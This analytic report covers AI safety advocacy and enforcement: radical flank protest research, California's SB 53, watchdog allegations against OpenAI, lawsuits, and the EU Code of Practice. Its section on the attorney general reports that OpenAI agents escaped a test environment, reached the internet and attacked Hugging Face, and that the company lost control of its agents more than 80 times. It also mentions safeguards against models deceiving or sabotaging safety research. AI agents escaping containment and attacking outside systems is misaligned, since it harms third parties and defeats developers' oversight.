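Researchers call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who first studied it systematically, argues in *Radical Flank Effects* that radicals can help or harm moderates, depending on which aims and tactics third parties such as donors, officials or the public regard as legitimate. Radicals may help by making moderates look reasonable, or do harm if outsiders decide that the whole movement is like its most extreme members.

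Haines compared the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and the money came from donors such as foundations, churches, unions and companies. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards, while that of the two most radical organisations generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates, although many people assumed they had driven donors away from the whole movement.

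The data are weak. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) points out that 46% of the outside income was either estimated or missing, and that Haines left out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal was central to his argument. The totals also don't show why donors gave, and many may have given more because they had come to support civil rights. Haines also credited radical pressure for laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met old demands of the moderates. The threat of disorder may have hurried Congress along, but the Black Panther Party was founded in 1966, after both laws had passed.

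Experiments can avoid the problem of motive, because the researchers decide who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports one experiment on animal rights with about 1,100 people and another on climate change with about 1,650. In each, participants first read about a group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied separately. They then read about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. It wanted either to end the use of fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year.

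When the second group used radical tactics, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on the longer scale of the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if tactics made no difference. The radicals lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

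Radical aims did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment. This counts against Elmore's hope that a call for a pause will make milder rules look reasonable, because PauseAI makes a drastic demand but forbids its members to use unlawful tactics. The experiments don't rule her theory out, though, because they measured what ordinary people thought of a group, whereas a governor comparing two bills looks at their demands. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate in that way, without any disruptive protest.

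Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a benefit to moderates more likely to appear, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily see the contrast. They also compared moderates paired with a radical group to moderates paired with a peaceful one, so the results don't show that moderates are better off with radicals than on their own.

Researchers have also tested the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a small British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new fossil fuel projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for five days. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people just before the protests and again up to ten days after they ended. The share who supported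 Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

Social Change Lab found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the whole link was causal, it would explain about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The COP27 climate summit, which opened the day before the protests, may explain much of the rest.

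The researchers reply that general climate news can't explain the link. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, which they attribute largely to coverage of the summit, but it did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The reply is fair, but it also means the study found no sign that greater awareness of the group raised support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, at -0.05, though this could easily be chance.

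Other experiments have found clearer harm. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in all according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In every experiment, people supported a movement less when its members took actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five of the six they also supported its central cause less. Participants tended to see such actions as immoral, felt less connected to the movement and stopped identifying with it. Participants' politics made little difference, so protesters can't assume that they put off only existing opponents.

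Feinberg and Willer worked on both sets of experiments, and the results are compatible because a blockade can damage the group behind it while helping a more moderate one. Yet the largest of these experiments, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to a more moderate group. Researchers asked 8,001 French people about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group behind it and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the four protests and a control group, each had about 1,600 people, which should have been enough to detect a gain for the moderate group as big as the one Simpson and colleagues reported.

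Smaller experiments give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that radicals increased support for moderates among 485 people who read about a British campaign for sustainable university catering. Among 455 people who read about an American campaign against fracking, the radicals lost support instead. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Disruption turned participants against the activists but not against the wider climate movement.

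People may misjudge how protests affect their own views. In University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive protest reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and only 13% said it increased it. But when the researchers reminded some respondents of the protests, their beliefs about climate change did not shift. Protests could still reduce people's support for climate policy without changing their belief in climate change.

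These studies mostly found that radical tactics hurt the group that uses them. Moderates sometimes gain a little, but none of the studies found that the protests raised overall support for the protesters' policies. AI groups have another reason for caution. Social Change Lab suspects that moderates benefit most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart, and few voters could tell PauseAI from Encode.

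Moderate groups can try to make clear how they differ from radical ones. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced in which he had talked of burning down AI laboratories. He later said he regretted the language. Opponents have an incentive to blur the difference. Grant Shapps, when he was energy secretary in Britain's Conservative government, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

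### From attention to policy

A protest can change the political agenda without changing public opinion, so Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined the effects of Just Stop Oil's protests on public opinion and on policy separately in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. They also separated effects on the group's demand from effects on the climate movement, which can face harsher policing even while its demand makes progress.

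Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. The number of British newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a similar surge in articles about Just Stop Oil. The protests may have caused some of this increase, but the two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer, which would have led to coverage anyway.

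Much of the publicity left out what Just Stop Oil wanted. Only about 14% of the articles that named the group mentioned licences. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the share of articles that quoted activists fell by about half, and more of them quoted annoyed members of the public and businesses.

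Just Stop Oil wanted a ban on new licences. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, by July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip in support to government arguments about energy security, because Conservative voters changed their minds most. That seems right, but Just Stop Oil may still have contributed, since ministers used the group in making those arguments. Politicians also cited its protests as a reason for tougher laws against disruption.

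Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests in March 2025, claiming that it had won its demand for no new licences. Labour had come out against new licences, but Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. Answering that would take evidence from inside the parties, such as dated drafts of the policy or the recollections of people who wrote it, rather than opinion polls or counts of newspaper articles.

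Supporters of disruption have a better example in Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in a campaign for home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said that its direct action had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the campaign had greatly raised the profile of insulation, and that moderate groups then gained ground and won real policy changes. Berglund and colleagues agree that the campaign drew more attention to insulation. It is harder to show that this attention changed policy, because rising energy prices had also given ministers a reason to care about insulation.

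### At which stage does pressure work?

Drawing on the history of women's suffrage, King and colleagues theorize that each legislative stage is harder for a movement than the last, which may help explain why attention so often fails to become law. A single sympathetic legislator can introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority. In many American states, a constitutional amendment to give women the vote needed more than a simple majority, followed by a referendum of male voters. Legislators also had more to lose as a bill advanced. They could introduce a suffrage bill to please campaigners and expect it to fail with little notice, but voting for it at the end might change the electorate that would decide the next election.

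King and colleagues found that suffragists' tactics and organisation made less difference once a bill came to a vote. The movement may still have mattered at that stage, because the study compared stronger and weaker campaigns and so can't show what would have happened with no campaign. Bills that reach a vote also tend to have substantial support already, which leaves campaigners less to change.

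The Equal Rights Amendment would have added a guarantee of equal legal rights regardless of sex to the US Constitution. Congress passed it in 1972, and 22 states ratified it within a year. Only 13 more did so over the next five years, leaving it three states short of ratification. Congress extended the deadline to June 1982, but that month the Illinois Senate failed to approve the amendment, despite personal appeals from Jimmy Carter and all-night vigils.

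*When Do Movements Matter?* (2004), by Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak, argues that women's organisations made a difference to whether states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, but that how much depended on political conditions such as whether they had allies in office. *The Stages of the Policy Process and the Equal Rights Amendment* (2006), by Soule and Brayden King, followed the amendment through the state legislatures and found that the movement had more influence in the early stages. King also worked on the suffrage study, so that study and the 2006 paper both test one research group's theory, and both concern women's rights in American states. Berglund and colleagues cite similar findings about the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements, whose protests rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies.

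Some evidence, however, suggests that protest can help. Waging Nonviolence (2022) summarises research on 25 issues in Belgium, in which large protests made legislation more likely and frequent protests influenced government decisions. AI groups have not yet organised a protest on the scale of a large national demonstration, so these findings give them little reason for confidence. Amenta (2010) also notes in a review of the research that governments shape movements as well as responding to them, and a government that is already preparing a law may give people a reason to march.

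None of this research shows that confrontation improves legal text. A campaign can win a law that is weak or lacks the clauses it cared about most. Marchers are unlikely to know about an amendment like the one that narrowed SB 53's duty to report stolen model weights. Public pressure could still help the negotiators who do know, if it makes their threat to abandon a weakened bill more believable. To test that, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with the timing of protests and with legislators' private comments about the protests.

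Britain's proposed ban on superintelligence has reached only the easiest stage in King and colleagues' theory. An MP risks little by signing ControlAI's statement, or by introducing a bill that the government won't support. Labour MPs would risk far more by defying their own government and voting for that bill, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many would do so.

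## What do watchdog groups do once an AI law is in force?

In 2025, a watchdog group that caught an AI company ignoring its own safety plan could do little more than embarrass the company. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so failing to follow one could now violate state law.

Under SB 53, companies still decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says this sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Much of a watchdog's work under the law is therefore comparing a company's safety framework with its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

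Outsiders who find a discrepancy can do little except publicise it and report it to the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. They can't make a company hand over test results or unredacted documents. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

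The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was short of technical staff too. In November 2025 his office planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A group that had already read hundreds of pages of company documents could save such an office a lot of work.

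### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which grades models by how dangerous their abilities are. The rating meant OpenAI thought the model might help people do significant harm by hacking.

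At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the extra safeguards. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had written that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

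The two sides therefore disagreed about both the wording and the facts. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That is a strong argument, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks at any time, so OpenAI could have clarified its binding promise there rather than in a remark in one model's safety report.

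It is harder to say who was right about the model's autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion doubtful, but a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has the kind of autonomy the framework refers to. Outsiders couldn't run the internal tests that might have settled the question.

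The dispute also exposed a weakness in the law. If a company risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise but can argue that it kept a vague one, its lawyers will prefer vague promises. Officials can reduce this incentive only by insisting that frameworks contain enough detail for outsiders to check.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for such a policy, but it means a watchdog doesn't know whether officials are pursuing an allegation, have rejected it or have never read it.

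### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the European code of practice. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would rate the model from tier one to tier three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

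Four months later the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. OpenAI had graded GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

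OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. On the web page for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company similarly wrote that its internal practices "go beyond current legal requirements". That may be true of the practices as a whole, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would commit to four tiers per model and then publish none.

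OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be over whether it had also met SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Loss of control is the hardest omission to defend, because a model escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers listed in the law.

The September allegations are stronger than the one from February because anybody can check them by opening three system cards and looking for a number between one and three. To judge the February allegation, about GPT-5.3-Codex, an official has to interpret a disputed sentence and then estimate how autonomous a model is. The more specific framework made OpenAI easier to check, which suggests that watchdogs should press for detailed frameworks even where they can't get stricter rules.

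Other outsiders are checking whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure as a for-profit corporation with a public mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows these agreements, considers the most important concession to be that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, when they make decisions about safety and security. This is harder to monitor than a missing tier because outsiders would need to know what the directors discussed.

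### What the attorney general did

By early December 2026, Bonta had apparently announced no penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases. He sued OpenAI, but over a different event and mainly under much older laws.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development temporarily. If so, continuing would have broken the kind of promise that SB 53 covers. But the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. One likely reason is that SB 53 requires companies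 to report a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law and invited anyone with information to come forward, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

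Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and continued risky tests despite evidence that it could not contain its models. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

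OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

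The older laws probably suited Bonta because they cover dangerous conduct, whereas SB 53 mostly penalises missing documents, false statements and broken promises. They also offer stronger remedies, and Bonta is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from unlawful practices. The fines are small by comparison, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a separate violation for every customer who had relied on a misleading statement.

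No public evidence connects the Midas Project's allegations to this suit. Bonta's argument that OpenAI disregarded its own policies resembles the group's, but the Hugging Face attack gave him reason enough to investigate. In September the Midas Project could tell from reading what OpenAI had published that there was no tier for loss of control, but it took an investigator with legal powers to uncover the 80 losses of control.

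Suing OpenAI carried some political risk. California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued anyway, but it is unclear whether he would have done so over missing paperwork, without a cyberattack that made headlines around the world.

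### How much does the threat of a fine deter?

The calculation below shows what a watchdog can add and why the fine may not matter much. The $1 million maximum fine per violation and the $500 million revenue threshold come from SB 53. The other numbers, including the probabilities and costs, are illustrative.

The expected fine for a violation is the chance of enforcement multiplied by the penalty. Suppose that, without a watchdog, somebody notices 20% of violations and the attorney general penalises a quarter of those. The chance of enforcement is then 5%, and with a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $50,000. If a watchdog raises the share noticed to 80%, the chance of enforcement rises to 20% and the expected fine to at most $200,000. A company with revenues of $500 million a year takes in that much in less than four hours.

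Publicity costs a company money even if the attorney general does nothing. Suppose each violation that comes to light costs the company $2 million in lost sales, legal work and staff time. If a violation has an 80% chance of coming to light, the expected cost is $1.6 million, eight times the expected fine of $200,000. A company that could save $1 million by skipping a promised safeguard would profit from doing so if it faced only the fine. With publicity as well, the expected cost of skipping it would be $1.8 million, so keeping the promise would be cheaper.

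The result depends heavily on the $2 million figure, which is invented. Business customers might drop a supplier that breaks its safety promises, or they might not care as long as its model writes good code. Bad press in February did not prevent another dispute in September. Repeated accusations may also lose their effect if officials never act on them, because journalists will eventually stop treating them as news.

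The maximum penalty also depends on how violations are counted. The Midas Project alleged at least three, but each of the four tiers missing from each of three releases could count separately, making 12 violations and raising the maximum from $3 million to $12 million. Either maximum is unlikely because the law scales the penalty to the severity of the violation.

### Auditors, incident reports and emergency powers

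The disputes of 2026 were about details that SB 53 leaves open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, treats several of these details as decisions that will shape California's oversight for years. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, build its capacity for independent evaluation, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

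The Midas Project's cases show why these questions matter. A requirement for precise frameworks might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack.

The Carnegie report's writers came from Carnegie, universities and research groups such as GovAI, Transluce and the Ada Lovelace Institute. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Others on the project have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. The campaign groups that sponsored SB 53 do not appear among the writers or advisers, so groups that get a law passed may leave much of the advice on implementing it to specialists.

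Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. Both return to an idea that legislators had cut from SB 53, but neither goes as far. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires any developer to have an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system in which the state approves "independent verification organizations". If somebody sues an AI company over harm, an audit by one of these organizations is relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it. The state must publish its approval criteria by 1 May 2027. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state register from 2029 and to meet standards for independence and reporting. Bauer-Kahan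 said that the industry should not "grade its own homework", but developers can still decline an outside audit under these laws.

Newsom went further in Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September. He told state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. The agencies had until 16 November. By the end of that month Newsom had issued recommendations for additional laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will largely decide what becomes of them. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree they are urgent.

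Advocacy groups had put two of these ideas, audits and kill switches, before Newsom two years earlier in SB 1047. The crisis seems to have done more than that bill's sponsors to revive the proposals, though the sponsors can fairly claim to have kept them available until then. By August, OpenAI itself was asking California to toughen the law. In a post that month, it argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

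Credit for the audit laws is harder to assign. Moses names only two organisations that focus on extinction risk and have people working on California policy. One is Encode, which wants enforced minimum standards for models before release. The other is Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes trust and safety in the transition to AI. Moses also repeats an estimate that only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in the state. A group that small would struggle to follow two audit laws, an executive order and the implementation of SB 53 while also drafting new bills.

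### New York and the whistleblowers

New York began preparing to enforce the RAISE Act before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to use a confidential online portal to report dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies. Mondaq lists laws that her office can use in the meantime, including the state's data security rules and a federal anti-hacking law.

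On 17 November James announced a unit to enforce New York's AI laws, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. Legal 500 describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country devoted only to AI. The unit will also develop policy proposals and give technical help to colleagues. Watchdogs in the state should then have permanent officials to approach, who will gradually learn which groups send reliable evidence. The office is still recruiting the unit's lawyers.

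It is unclear whether advocacy groups contributed directly to the unit, since James's office had helped draft the RAISE Act and already had its own interest in enforcing it. Groups that supported the act did contribute indirectly, by helping to give the unit a law to enforce.

Whistleblowers can give watchdogs information that isn't in published documents. A safety engineer may know that a company skipped a test, or that it assigned a model a high risk tier and chose not to publish the tier. But SB 53 does not protect contractors. They can respond to Bonta's invitation to send information, which is open to everybody, but they could lose their jobs for doing so.

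Watchdog groups can also tell potential whistleblowers which office to approach and what protection they have, and help them find a lawyer before they copy any documents. A group that publishes everything it learns may not be the best suited to this, since a source might need secrecy more than publicity.

### Asking a court to halt new models

Some groups went beyond monitoring SB 53 and sued AI companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. They cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity.

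The nonprofits couldn't sue for penalties under SB 53, so they used California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of advancing AI. They probably make this claim because private parties generally can't sue under this law unless they have lost money or property.

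A halt at all five companies would be an extraordinary order, and the plaintiffs may not expect to get it. Even a failed suit can attract attention, and one that survives the early stages might force companies to disclose documents that no watchdog could otherwise obtain. But an early defeat could produce a ruling that makes it harder for other groups to sue.

The suit fits poorly with the idea that groups moderate once rules exist. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, and the plaintiffs were demanding far more than the sponsors of SB 1047 ever had. But none of the four plaintiffs had sponsored SB 53. The law may have satisfied the groups that won it, while the summer's cyberattacks prompted others to act. The movement as a whole would then look more radical even though no single group had changed.

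A better test is to follow the same groups over time. Encode sponsored SB 53, publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework within weeks of the law taking effect, and has since asked for binding safety standards. The Midas Project supported the bill and accused OpenAI of breaking the law twice in eight months. Neither group has become less willing to confront a company, but their criticism is narrow and technical, citing specific passages in documents. They direct their accusations at OpenAI and treat the attorney general as a possible ally.

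Two groups are too few to show a general pattern, and both chose this kind of work before SB 53 existed, but their record suggests that a law can give campaigners better grounds for confrontation rather than a reason to stop. SB 53's weakness may also have encouraged the more drastic suit, because a group that believes the next model could be catastrophic will not be satisfied with the right to point out a missing risk tier.

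Bonta filed his own suit four days after the nonprofits, under the same unfair competition law. They can't claim to have prompted it, because he had been investigating since September and could hardly have prepared such a complaint in that time. Their demand also goes much further than his, since they want five companies to stop making new models and he wants a court to change how one company tests its models.

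## How do groups take part in writing and applying Europe's AI rules?

The European Union wrote many of the details of its AI Act after enacting it, which gave advocacy groups more chances to influence the rules than American groups had with SB 53. The groups in Europe commented on drafts, joined online meetings and sent experts to technical committees. AI companies did all of this too, with more staff and better access, and they could also threaten not to sign the code of practice.

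### What the AI Act left open

The Act came into force in August 2024. It gives companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, broadly worded duties, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but until formal standards arrive in August 2027 or later, companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security is for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

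Technical standards serve a similar purpose for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers, schools or courts use to make decisions about people. The Commission also publishes guidelines on topics such as which uses of AI the Act bans.

The duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, and impose fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

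By December 2026 officials could also enforce the Act's bans and most of its rules on labelling AI-generated content. An amendment that year had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

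### How experts drafted the Code

In July 2024 the AI Office invited organisations to help draw up the Code. The 13 independent experts it appointed to lead four working groups included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of its dangers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society and universities attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024). The office had already received almost 430 responses to a public consultation.

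The experts then worked in rounds, each time publishing a draft, discussing it with the working groups online, taking written comments and revising the text. Participants had two weeks to comment in writing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft, in November, drew 354 written comments. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025.

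All participants could comment in writing, but speaking was harder. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants had no chat and could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said they could react to other speakers only with emojis.

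The European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* gives a more favourable account, in which participants could give spoken feedback, question the experts and answer polls. Both accounts can be true, because people could apply for speaking slots, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

Voting on questions helps people who can organise, but the AI Office made organising difficult by not giving participants a full list of names. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

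Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts in every round. The first was on 23 October 2024, before a draft existed, so the companies could influence the text that everyone else would later comment on. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to be transparent about the discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said other participants never received the minutes.

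Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the main meetings, but not of the workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The companies' advantage seems to have lasted until the end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was ending.

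Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and often quotes people anonymously, so its account warrants some caution. But the Commission's own timetable confirms the extra workshops, the most important part of the complaint.

The group also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the other two also had ties to large AI companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments, which would have given them some influence over what the experts read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties were not necessarily a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing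 EU's AI Code*).

### What changed between drafts

The biggest dispute was over which risks companies would have to assess. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, from a weaker category of additional risks that companies only had to consider. In lobbying papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the weaker category, and the third draft put it there.

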